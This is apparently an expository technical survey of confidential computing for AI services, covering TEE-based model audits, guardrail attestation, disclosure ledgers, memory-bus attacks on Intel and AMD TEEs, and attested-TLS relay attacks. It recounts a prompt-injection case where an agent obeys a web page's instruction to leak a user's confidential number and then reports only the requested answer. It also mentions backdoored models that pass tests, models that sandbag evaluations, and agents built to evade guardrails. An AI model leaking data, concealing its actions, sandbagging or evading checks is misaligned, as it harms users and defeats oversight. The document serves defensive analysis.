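Even when the attestation chain is valid, a user learns only the hashes of the model's files. If the provider keeps the weights secret, nobody else can test the model those hashes identify. An independent auditor could test it, but the provider may not want to hand over the weights, and the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions in case the provider trains the model on them.

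*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE that neither side controls. In each of its three protocols, the TEE first boots from a public image, generates a key pair, and puts the public key in an attestation report. The other parties then check the report and encrypt their files under that key.

- **Preparation.** The provider uploads the model M. The TEE produces a smaller version, M_q, by storing each weight with fewer bits, and publishes an attestation that links H(M) to H(M_q).
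- **Audit.** The provider uploads M_q, and the auditor uploads the test program C and the test data D. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score R with the hashes of everything that went into it.
- **Inference.** A new TEE obtains these attestations from a public log and accepts a model only if its hash matches. With each answer, the user receives a signed statement that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

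In simplified form, the audit produces

sign(k, (m, H(M_q), H(C), H(D), R))

where k is the attestation key and m the measurement of the public image. Here the hardware does sign the model's hash, which the measured software computes at runtime, so the same image can test any number of models. The score belongs to the hashed model because the TEE hashes the copy that it then tests. A provider who wanted to have a good model tested and then serve a worse one would need two models with the same hash. The TEE runs C in a sandbox, since a malicious test program might otherwise interfere with the hashes or the score.

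The connection is looser if the provider has M_q tested but serves M. The first attestation shows that M_q came from M by a known procedure, but not that the two would get the same score. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of M_q as a valid approximation.

They built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's technology for isolated VMs, which means that users have to trust Amazon as both hardware vendor and cloud operator. It ran a version of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights on four processor cores. The benchmarks covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarisation and toxic conversation, with 500 prompts from each:

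| | In the enclave | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave hardly affected the scores. The GPU was more accurate because it used more precise weights and a different context size. Schnabl and colleagues report that inference in the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the second figure matches the ratio of CPU cost without an enclave to GPU cost. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

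Most of this overhead comes from running a language model on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a confidential GPU could reduce it to about five times. Even that estimate may be too high, because well-configured inference lost little speed in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Overhead is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to such audits.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several vendors, so that each user can choose which vendor's attestation to trust. But every additional TEE receives the weights and the test data, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both.

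### Proving that a guardrail ran

An audit describes a model before deployment, whereas *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) is about evidence for individual answers. It considers a developer who claims that their AI agent uses a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. The developer wants to keep the agent secret, so users can't check the claim by inspecting it.

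In their system, the TEE first loads and measures an open-source wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The developer's private agent arrives afterwards and isn't part of the measurement, but all its inputs, answers and tool calls have to pass through the wrapper. For a question x and an answer r, the wrapper requests a report that contains

(m, H(x, r))

The user compares m with the measurement of the public wrapper and recomputes the hash from the question and answer. If both match, the measured guardrail handled this exchange.

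Jin and colleagues tested the system with the agent software OpenClaw on AWS Nitro Enclaves. The checks detected all 10 attempts to modify the guardrail, as well as 100 altered attestations and 100 altered answers. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect these changes, so the test mainly confirms that the implementation works. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25–38% slower, and producing a report took about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one, because the enclave keeps its whole software environment in memory.

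The evidence doesn't prove that an agent is safe. A guardrail can run and still miss unsafe content. In the content safety test, Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, found only 54% of the unsafe cases. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and build an agent that evades it. If the agent can execute commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts, which the enclave can't execute.

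The prototype also could not show which weights produced a reply, because Llama Guard 3 and GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, each ran on an outside company's servers. The report shows only that the wrapper sent the text to a certain service and acted on the reply. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether they trust such services, and they warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

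### Recording what leaves the machine

An agent can leak a user's secret even when every attested component works as intended. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* describes a demonstration in which a user gave an agent a confidential reference number and asked it not to send the number to anyone. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to put the number into another web address and open that address. The agent followed the instruction, then reported the opening hours without mentioning what it had done.

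The system in that paper, CORDE, does not try to prevent such mistakes. It guarantees a record of them. Before user data leaves the VM, the service has to enter the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that the user can read. With u for the user, x for the data and d for the recipient, the property has the same form as those that researchers prove about protocols:

if disclosed(u, x, d) occurs, then recorded(u, x, d) occurred earlier

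The ledger runs in its own TEE. Attesting it is not enough, because the provider could run two ledgers with the same measurement, write to one, and show users the other. Each ledger therefore generates a key pair when it starts, and the inference service reports to users the ledger public key it was given. Users later check the signatures on their records with that key. The ledger numbers each user's records in sequence and signs the latest number along with a nonce from the user, so a missing or outdated record causes an error.

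An automatic check looks for code that could leak data without recording it. The check took less than eight minutes to cover 41,622 statements, including those in the libraries that the agent program calls. However, it does not cover vLLM, the software that runs the model. CORDE assumes that vLLM keeps users' requests apart and sends nothing outside. The attack on NEAR AI showed that a flaw in this kind of software, which also includes SGLang, can break this assumption.

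In a benchmark of 723 tasks, all 13,402 requests that the agent sent to outside tools had a matching record, and the records added 0.44% to the average time per task. CORDE's threat model assumes a provider who avoids leaving suspicious evidence. A provider who didn't mind leaving such evidence could "declare" a user's data in encrypted form, and the user would see only that something unreadable had left the machine.

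### Public logs and reproducible builds

A measurement is useful only if the reference value is trustworthy, and that value usually comes from the provider. A dishonest provider could publish one value for everybody and give a single target a second value for a backdoored version.

A public log makes this difficult. It is a list to which the provider can add entries but from which it can't remove them unnoticed. Most logs use a tree of hashes. With four measurements, the value at the top is:

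root = H(H(m₁ ‖ m₂) ‖ H(m₃ ‖ m₄))

To show that m₂ is in the log, the provider sends the client m₁ and H(m₃ ‖ m₄), which the client combines with m₂ to recompute the root. Any change to an entry changes the root. If clients accept only measurements in the log, the provider has to list the backdoored version where researchers can find it. The provider could still show different roots to different people, so they need to compare roots or rely on independent witnesses.

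The log contains only fingerprints. To find out what a fingerprint stands for, an outsider needs either the binary or published source code with a reproducible build, so that:

H(build(source)) = the hash in the log

Existing services differ in how much of this they offer. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a forerunner of Meta's service. An Apple device sends data only to a server whose software appears in a public log. Apple promised to publish the binary of every production version, along with the source code of some components. Researchers can therefore analyze the binaries, but they can't rebuild all of the software from source. The servers use Apple's own chips, so Apple is both the operator and the hardware vendor.

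According to sysdesign-wiki's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta lists the digests of its VM images on a ledger run by another company. It has also released the source of some components and extended its bug bounty to Private Processing. Trail of Bits adds that Meta now publishes the identities of authorised servers in external logs. Meta has made progress on letting outsiders reproduce the VM images, but they still can't do so fully.

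The published audit gives outsiders some further evidence. It lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partially, and chose to leave eight minor ones unfixed. One serious issue involved firmware updates. WhatsApp relied on the version number that the firmware reported in the attestation report, so compromised old firmware could have been accepted as new. The client now takes the number from AMD's signed certificate.

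Google announced Private AI Compute in 2025 for its Gemini models, which run on Google's own AI chips. At launch, the main outside evidence was a review that Google had commissioned from the security company NCC Group, and users had to rely on it more than on anything they could inspect themselves. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) is a white paper about a design. Readers can criticise the design, but the paper contains no measurement that a customer could compare with a running server.

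Smaller providers often publish more, but publication helps only if competent people read the code. Miller knows of one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and a reseller called Venice share. Volunteers do the rest of the reviewing. Venice offers what it calls end-to-end encryption, but the key for encrypting the answers travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server rewrites it every time. Anyone who controlled that server could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the code since March 2026, including Miller's own, had missed the problem.

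### The objection from encrypted messaging

In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the company that runs the service can't read the messages. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) object to AI features that send messages to a company's server for processing. They don't accept that TEEs resolve the conflict between these features and secure messaging. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device.

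Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* likewise argues that TEEs can't provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. It argues that adding AI to encrypted chats stretches the meaning of an "end" to include a company's computer.

The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, describes how the protection might fail. If someone forced Meta to extract the secret signing key from one of its Private Processing servers, any computer with that key could falsely attest that a TEE held its own encryption key. WhatsApp would then encrypt messages to that encryption key, and whoever held it could read them. Foreshadow had already shown that such signing keys could be extracted on SGX.

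Providers reply that the features are voluntary and the safeguards are open to inspection. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that using Meta AI will remain optional, that WhatsApp will show when a feature uses Private Processing, and that people can keep their most sensitive chats out of AI features. Trail of Bits, whose auditors found the flaws, regards them as mistakes in implementation and deployment, and still concludes that TEEs can support private AI features if developers are rigorous about the details.

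In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that a provider can prevent misuse without seeing users' data. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says that automated software reviews each request, and that OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* points out that even such small signals could accumulate over many reviews. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes OpenAI's private inference service as an alpha version, open to a few customers, that combines confidential computing with verifiable controls.

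These replies show that a TEE is better than an ordinary server, which is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise paste a message into a chatbot. They do not show that it matches end-to-end encryption, where a company under pressure has no key to hand over, because a company using a TEE has a machine that contains one. The objection therefore holds against any claim that an encrypted chat stays just as private when it is processed in a TEE.

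### Identity and behaviour

All these designs identify models by their hashes. Like software measurements, hashes establish identity but not quality. If the provider keeps the weights secret, users can verify that today's model is the same as yesterday's, but this gives them no reason to think the model is good.

Attestable audits go some way towards answering this, because they attach a test result to the hash. But the result covers only the questions in the test. Suppose f is an honest model and f′ a version with a backdoor, which behaves differently only when the input contains a secret phrase:

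f′(x) = f(x) for every x without the phrase

If none of the test questions contains the phrase, f and f′ receive the same score, and the TEE correctly certifies a good score for the backdoored model. Schnabl and colleagues also mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. An attested test would accurately record their misleading results too. Keeping the questions secret prevents providers from training for the test, but users then can't judge the test's quality themselves and have to trust the auditor, or a regulator who has seen the questions.

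A hash can also be stricter than a user needs. If a provider changes one weight in the sixth decimal place, the hash changes completely, although nobody could tell the two models apart by their answers. Every such change requires a new reference value and, strictly speaking, a new audit.

Conversely, identical weights can give different answers if the system prompt differs. The way a server groups requests can also change answers by slightly altering the numerical results. CORDE used a special mode in vLLM to prevent this.

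Even so, knowing which model is running makes evidence about its behaviour far more useful. A test result then applies to every server that proves it has the same model and settings, rather than only to whatever the provider was running on the day of the test. If the weights are public, as with Qwen3-32B, anyone can download the files, check their hashes and study the model, and a flaw that one researcher finds is relevant to everyone using the model with that hash. For a secret model, the benefit is smaller. The provider can't secretly replace it with a cheaper one, and after an accident an investigator can establish which model was in use. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to prove in court that the model driving it was the one that had passed the audit.

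## Physical attacks on server memory (from 2024)

Everything a user can infer about a model depends on the measurement in the VM's attestation report. On an Intel TDX server, the firmware encrypts that measurement and keeps it in ordinary memory modules outside the processor. The server's owner can still unplug a module, alter it, or put a small circuit board between it and the processor. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers published five attacks that use this kind of access. The latest, DDRop, used $159 worth of parts to make a genuine TDX machine produce an attestation report for software it was not running.

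### What larger memories cost

The first version of SGX could detect an attacker who restored old memory contents. It kept a counter i for each block of memory, increased it with every write, and used it in the encryption. For a key k, an address a and plaintext p, the ciphertext was

c = encrypt(k, a, i, p)

If an attacker restored the ciphertext from write 6 after write 7, the processor would check it with i = 7 and detect the mismatch. The counters were in memory too, so the attacker could also try to restore an old counter. SGX therefore arranged the counters in a tree, where each node held counters for the nodes below it. The root stays inside the processor, where an attacker cannot roll it back (*SecScale*, 2024).

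The tree gets expensive as memory grows. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper that Intel first published in 2021, explain that each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, Intel wanted to go from 512 MB of protected memory to 1 TB, or 2,048 times as much. Since 8³ = 512 and 8⁴ = 4,096, that would take four more levels. The tree takes up memory, and fetching its nodes uses bandwidth that programs need. Intel's engineers removed it from the server version of SGX, which encrypts without a counter:

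c = encrypt(k, a, p)

The same plaintext at the same address now always encrypts to the same ciphertext under a given key, and old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. The processor can no longer check that a read returns the latest value written, a guarantee called freshness. TDX and SEV-SNP also lack this guarantee.

Intel replaced the tree with access control. If the processor never lets outside software write to protected memory, that software cannot put old data there. According to Johnson and colleagues, the new design still protects against replay by software but no longer protects against replay by hardware.

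TDX has an optional stronger mode. In the default mode, called logical integrity, one bit per 64-byte line of memory records whether the line belongs to a confidential VM. Cryptographic integrity adds a 28-bit MAC to each line. In simplified form, with b for the ownership bit and k′ for the MAC key:

t = MAC(k′, a, b, c)

This detects altered ciphertext, ciphertext moved from another address, and data written under another VM's key. But the formula has no counter, so an old c with its old t still passes. Intel (2025) states in a technical paper that neither mode protects against physical replay. The MAC also takes up space otherwise used for error correction, so turning it on somewhat reduces the memory's reliability.

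### The assumption in the proofs

The firmware proofs for Arm, AMD and Intel platforms all use a rule so basic that it rarely attracts comment. If M is the memory and write(M, a, v) is the memory after the processor stores v at address a, then:

read(write(M, a, v), a) = v

If the firmware fills a new page table with empty entries but the write never reaches the memory module, the table keeps its old contents. The code has met its specification, and a proof that no page appears in two VMs' tables remains valid, but the processor follows entries that the firmware never validated.

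The proof is correct about a machine whose memory obeys the rule. Li and colleagues said openly that their theorem about Arm's firmware excludes the replay of old memory contents. A more cautious model could let a read return any value that the processor has ever written to that address:

read(M, a) ∈ {v₀, v₁, …, vₙ}

The isolation theorems would then fail for firmware that keeps its page tables in unprotected memory and cannot detect old entries. Designers could learn from such a failure which data most needs freshness. But verifying the firmware more thoroughly cannot make the original rule true.

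### From BadRAM to TEE.fail

Each attack removed a reason for thinking that the missing guarantee did not matter in practice:

| Attack | Platforms attacked | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Replayed encrypted memory and forged attestation |
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Read enclave data and forged an SEV-SNP measurement |
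| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | $159 | Put a false measurement in a genuine TDX report |

(DDR5 is the type of memory in current servers, and DDR4 is its predecessor.)

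BadRAM showed that a tampered memory module could bypass SEV-SNP's access control. The module made two addresses lead to the same physical location, and SEV-SNP protected only one of them. The researchers' talk *When Memory Lies* reports that this let them corrupt or replay a VM's ciphertext. TDX and the server version of SGX withstood the attack. *Rogue Memory* explains that Intel's firmware already checked for duplicate addresses at startup, and the memory stored a record of which locations were protected. After BadRAM, AMD added a startup check.

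Battering RAM got past those checks because its duplicate addresses appear only after startup. Researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham developed the attack, which uses a module that KU Leuven says costs under 50 euros. On SGX, the attack recovered an enclave's plaintext. On SEV-SNP, it caused AMD's security processor to read back an old measurement and attest a backdoored VM as legitimate (Keysight, 2025). The researchers blamed designs that omit freshness checks "in favor of larger protected memory sizes" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

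WireTap is a passive attack that observes memory traffic without altering it. Equal plaintexts produce equal ciphertexts, so an attacker who watches the traffic can build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to plaintexts. Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted cryptographic keys from SGX systems this way. Intel acknowledges in its technical paper that its encryption protects against physical attackers only if they see the ciphertext once, as someone would after stealing a memory module.

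These two attacks worked only on DDR4, so they did not affect TDX. TEE.fail, from the WireTap team, extended the listening attack to DDR5. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000, largely from second-hand parts, and said that hobbyists could do the same.

They extracted the provisioning certification key (PCK) from an Intel machine with a fully up-to-date status. As the formal models of TDX had predicted, they could then certify their own attestation key and sign TDX or SGX reports with any contents on any computer, even one without a TEE. Foreshadow had allowed similar forgeries in 2018, but Intel could fix that flaw with new microcode. Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

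The stolen key also undermined evidence about GPUs, because only measured software in the VM links a GPU's report to that VM. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the VM's report, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They tested this on two applications, including a front end for a language model, built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. The attack did not extract a key from the GPU or break its isolation.

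The same equipment can also read applications' keys, so replacing Intel's attestation keys would not solve the whole problem. Without needing to forge attestation evidence, Chuang and colleagues took a private key from an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million, and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network's data.

### DDRop and the forged measurement

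TEE.fail could read memory traffic but not change it, and it had to slow the memory down, which a careful observer might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that runs at DDR5's full speed and drops chosen writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system through its memory, rather than only read data from it.

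The $159 covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly costs. The attacker must already control the server's startup firmware and its operating system or hypervisor, and needs one brief visit to install the device. The rest of the attack happens in software and doesn't require a bug in the victim's VM.

On TDX, the lost writes affect the page tables that the TDX Module maintains for each VM. The researchers used the lost writes to give their own VM access to memory it should not have been able to reach.

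They switched another customer's VM into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read the VM's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then copied the memory in plaintext and restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status did not change. The attack worked only in the default integrity mode.

The other result concerns attestation and holds in both modes. The researchers launched a rogue VM and replaced its stored launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. When the VM requested an attestation report, the TDX Module produced a valid one containing the false measurement.

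A relying party normally makes two inferences from such a report. In the notation of the protocol models, with launched(m) meaning that the VM started with the software that m identifies:

accepted(m, n) → produced(m, n)

produced(m, n) → launched(m)

TEE.fail breaks the first inference, because someone with a stolen key can forge a report that no TDX platform produced. DDRop breaks the second inference but not the first. The machine is genuine, its firmware is current, its keys are secret, and it produced the report in answer to the user's nonce. Symbolic models usually assume the second inference, so a tool that analyses the protocol with such a model would not find this attack.

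The attack does not require a firmware bug. The TDX Module correctly hashed the rogue VM's software at launch and stored the result, then later read the stored value and put it in the report. Even if someone proved that both functions meet their specifications, the report would still be false because the stored value changed in between.

Cryptographic integrity does not prevent the attestation attack because its MAC mainly separates one VM's data from another's. In the debug attack, the rogue VM and the victim use different keys, so the MAC check would fail when the rogue VM overwrites the victim's data. In the attestation attack, the rogue VM's memory and the record that holds its measurement use the same key, so anything the VM writes to that record gets a valid MAC. Old data from the same address and key also passes the check because the MAC has no counter.

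If the operator of an AI service can falsify the measurement, they could remove the loader's check, substitute another model, or add a program that copies every prompt, and the user's client would still find that m matches the published value. A confidential GPU would probably not reveal the change, because it accepts commands from whichever VM the operator assigns it to. De Meulemeester and colleagues do not report trying this with a GPU.

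Revocation is also less useful against DDRop than against a stolen key. Intel can revoke the certificate of a machine whose key it knows to be compromised. DDRop does not involve a stolen key, so Intel would first have to learn which machines had a device installed.

### What the attacks show about AMD

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on AMD platforms, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. TEE.fail also achieved less on AMD than on Intel. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from software inside a VM, not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Their test machine used Zen 5 processors with AMD's ciphertext-hiding feature, which does not stop someone who taps the memory bus. The software they attacked, OpenSSL, takes the same time whatever the key is, which is a standard defence against timing attacks but does not protect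 the key from this attack.

AMD's attestation has not necessarily held up better. Battering RAM had already produced a false SEV-SNP measurement on DDR4 machines. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* (2026) presented an attack that forges valid SEV-SNP reports without physical access. Like FABRICKED and BREAKFAST, it changes how the chip routes the security processor's memory accesses. Reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of memory, so the security processor's checks pass even though it has not properly set up the protections.

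An earlier attack, *CacheWarp*, also used only software. It discarded an SEV-SNP guest's recent changes from the processor's cache before they reached memory, so the guest kept using old values despite the reverse map table. Asad and colleagues note that the first two generations of SEV had no defence against replay. CacheWarp and Mior show that memory can fail to return the latest value even without physical access to the machine.

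### Whether physical access counts

Intel and AMD do not dispute the 2025 results. AMD's notice on Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, says the attack is outside the published threat model and AMD plans no mitigations. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

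Vendors can point to disclosures in their own documents. Intel stated in its first white paper on TDX that the technology does not defend against physical replay, and repeated this in its technical paper ten months before DDRop, so a customer who read both closely would have known about the gap.

But the same white paper says that customers can exclude the "operators of the cloud platform" from their trusted computing base. In the paper explaining why Intel dropped protection against physical replay, Johnson and colleagues write that most hardware owners would like to tell customers that they need not trust the owners to keep data private. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Goodin (2025) likewise contrasts the industry's assurances with these cheap attacks.

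De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which controls access to its own servers. They mention three ways in which an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs:

- a technician or contractor with access to the racks could install the device
- someone could tamper with the machine or its memory before delivery
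- law enforcement or a government could compel the provider to grant access

The vendors are right about what they promised in their technical documents, but as the researchers point out, the technology is usually sold with broader promises. How much this matters depends on who runs the server. At a large cloud company, the people who control the hypervisor may never enter the data centre, so an attack would require cooperation between departments or a decision by the company itself. At a small GPU provider, one person may control the hypervisor and have physical access to the server. Some blockchain networks let anybody join with a machine at home, provided it passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues single out these networks because their users have only a valid attestation report to rely on.

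A TEE still gives users substantial protection against a hacker in the provider's software, but the phrase "even from the cloud operator" overstates its protection against the provider or an authority that can give the provider orders.

### Remedies and what they cost

Restoring freshness checks would address the cause, but it requires new processors and brings back the overhead of a deeper tree of counters, more memory to hold it, and extra reads to check it. SecScale is one research design that aims to make such protection practical for servers. Chuang and colleagues call for more work on the problem and expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

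Putting memory inside the processor's package, as NVIDIA does in the H100, would leave no exposed connection where an attacker could insert a circuit board to intercept data. The attacker would have to open the package, which takes much more skill and equipment. The main drawback for a general-purpose server is capacity, because the manufacturer has to fix the amount of memory in advance and a package holds far less than a motherboard's sockets can.

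Some measures are available on existing machines, though none of them restores freshness:

| Measure | What it helps against | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on cryptographic integrity in TDX | DDRop's attack on another customer's VM | Weaker error correction, and no protection against the forged measurement |
| Add random data to secrets each time software writes them | Dictionaries of ciphertext, as in WireTap and TEE.fail | Changes to software and extra memory, and no protection against replay |
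| Accept only machines in known data centres | Machines in an attacker's home or office, and keys extracted from them | Trust in the data centre and in whoever keeps the list |
| Inspect servers physically | Devices already in place | Labour, access to the building, and repeated visits |

Several blockchain projects adopted the third measure, proof of location, after TEE.fail. A client checks the machine's certificate or identifier against a list of processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure building. A forger who extracts a key from a second-hand machine fails the check because that machine is not on the list, but an attacker who works in the secure building can still pass. Proof of location therefore reduces the number of people who could carry out an attack, but the operator, whom the TEE was supposed to exclude, is still one of them. It also means that having suitable hardware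 is no longer enough to join a network.

Independent inspection could in principle detect tampering by the operator as well. DDRop is harder to find than earlier DDR5 attacks, which needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory. Its device is compact, takes minutes to install and lets the memory run at normal speed, so an inspector would have to look at the memory sockets themselves. A clean result also applies only to the day of the visit. To rely on it for longer, a customer would need tamper-evident seals, continuous video or some other record that nobody had opened the server since, and the operator would have to let outsiders keep that record.

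## Attested connections and relayed evidence (from 2024)

An accurate attestation report can still describe a different machine from the one that receives the user's data, because the operator controls the network around the server and can send a connection anywhere. Services therefore use attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS so that the user's client can check both together. Since 2024, researchers have used ProVerif to show that several widely used designs do not establish which machine is at the other end of the connection.

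### How a TLS connection begins

In TLS 1.3, the current version, a connection begins roughly as follows:

1. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ with a nonce.
2. The server picks y and sends gʸ. Both sides can now compute gˣʸ, in the same kind of exchange that NVIDIA's driver and GPU use. They derive handshake keys from it, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
3. The server sends its certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a name such as example.com.
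4. The server signs all the messages so far with the matching private key.
5. The server sends a MAC over the handshake, and both sides derive application keys.
6. The client checks the signature and the MAC, sends a MAC of its own, and starts sending data under the application keys.

The two kinds of key depend on different parts of the exchange:

handshake key = f₁(gˣʸ, messages 1–2)

application key = f₂(gˣʸ, messages 1–5)

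Without the signature in step 4, an attacker in the middle could replace gˣ and gʸ and run one key exchange with the client and another with the server. The client requires a signature over the messages it received, which the attacker cannot produce without the server's private key.

### Before, during or after the handshake

Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, compares three points at which a machine can produce its evidence:

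| Timing | Example | What has to change besides the application | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Intel's RA-TLS | The way servers get certificates | Replay of old reports, diversion |
| During the handshake | TLS-a, a proposed internet standard | TLS itself | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | A later proposal that Sardar co-wrote | Nothing | None |

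Intel's researchers knew about relay attacks when they designed RA-TLS. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warns that a compromised machine could otherwise present evidence about a third machine. In RA-TLS, the server generates a key pair inside the TEE and has the hash of the public key included in its attestation report. It then sends the report inside a certificate that it signs itself, so TLS libraries need few changes. TLS-a adds a nonce, which the client sends in its first message, so the server has to request a new report for each connection. With k for the attestation key, m for the measurement, n for the nonce and pk for the server's public key, the reports are:

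RA-TLS: sign(k, (m, H(pk)))

TLS-a: sign(k, (m, n, H(pk)))

Attestation after the handshake leaves TLS unchanged. The two sides set up an ordinary connection and then exchange a nonce and a report over it. This takes an extra round trip, and the client has to check the report before sending its data. In 2024 Sardar still recommended attestation during the handshake because it had low latency and appeared at the time to be highly secure.

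### Diversion attacks

An ordinary certificate links the server's public key to its name. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura point out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026) that RA-TLS and TLS-a send attestation evidence instead, and the client never verifies who the server is. In a February 2025 message to the IETF's TLS group, Sardar gave the example of a client that wants to reach a bank. Under TLS-a, the client learns that the machine it has reached runs the expected software, but not that it belongs to the bank.

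An attacker can exploit this by renting a machine with a TEE, starting the same software on it, and redirecting the client there. The report is genuine, the measurement and nonce are correct, and the key matches, so the client accepts the connection. The data may still be less protected on this machine, because the launch measurement often omits settings and files that the software loads later, and here the attacker supplies them.

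The danger is greater if the attacker has extracted the attestation key of any machine, as the Foreshadow researchers did, because they can then sign a report with the expected measurement while running something else. Suppose the client wants to reach machine s and accepts attestation keys from a set of machines K:

without a certified name, the attacker needs to break any one machine in K

with a certified name, the attacker needs to break s

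K can include every up-to-date machine in the world that a chip manufacturer has certified. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft, and a hostile cloud operator has no reason to report it.

Sardar, Moustafa and Aura tested both protocols against 11 goals in ProVerif. RA-TLS failed seven goals and TLS-a failed six (Sardar 2025, *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*). Both protected the integrity of the evidence but failed to authenticate the server. RA-TLS also failed the freshness goal, because it uses no nonce.

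The recommended remedy is for the server to send both an ordinary certificate and attestation evidence. This is difficult because the message in step 4 has room for a signature by only one key, and the server now has to prove that it holds two. It is also unclear what name a confidential VM should have, who should issue it, and how the certified key should get into the VM.

The researchers modelled five ways of adding the certificate to TLS-a. All five restored server authentication, but four still did not link the evidence to the particular connection.

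### Relay attacks

In a diversion attack, the client's connection ends at a machine that can present acceptable evidence of its own, whereas in a relay attack it ends at the attacker's computer, which presents evidence from another machine. Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet investigated relay attacks in a paper accepted for the ESORICS conference in September 2026. They started from a version of TLS-a that already resisted diversion, so any attack they found would not depend on it.

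Designers try to prevent relaying by putting a value that identifies the connection, called a binder, into the field of the report that the guest can fill. To test a binder, the researchers compared the connection on which the client accepts evidence e with the one for which the server produced it. With s and s′ for the secrets the two sides use, the property is:

if client(e, s) and server(e, s′) both occur, then s = s′

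They checked three versions of this property. In G1, s is the shared secret gˣʸ; in G2, it is the handshake key, which encrypts the client's handshake messages; and in G3, it is the application key, which encrypts the client's data. G3 implies G2, which implies G1. For example, two sides with the same application key must have used the same gˣʸ and the same first five messages, so their handshake keys match too.

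Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, give these results:

| Binder | G1: shared secret | G2: handshake key | G3: application key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Separate attestation nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
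| Early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
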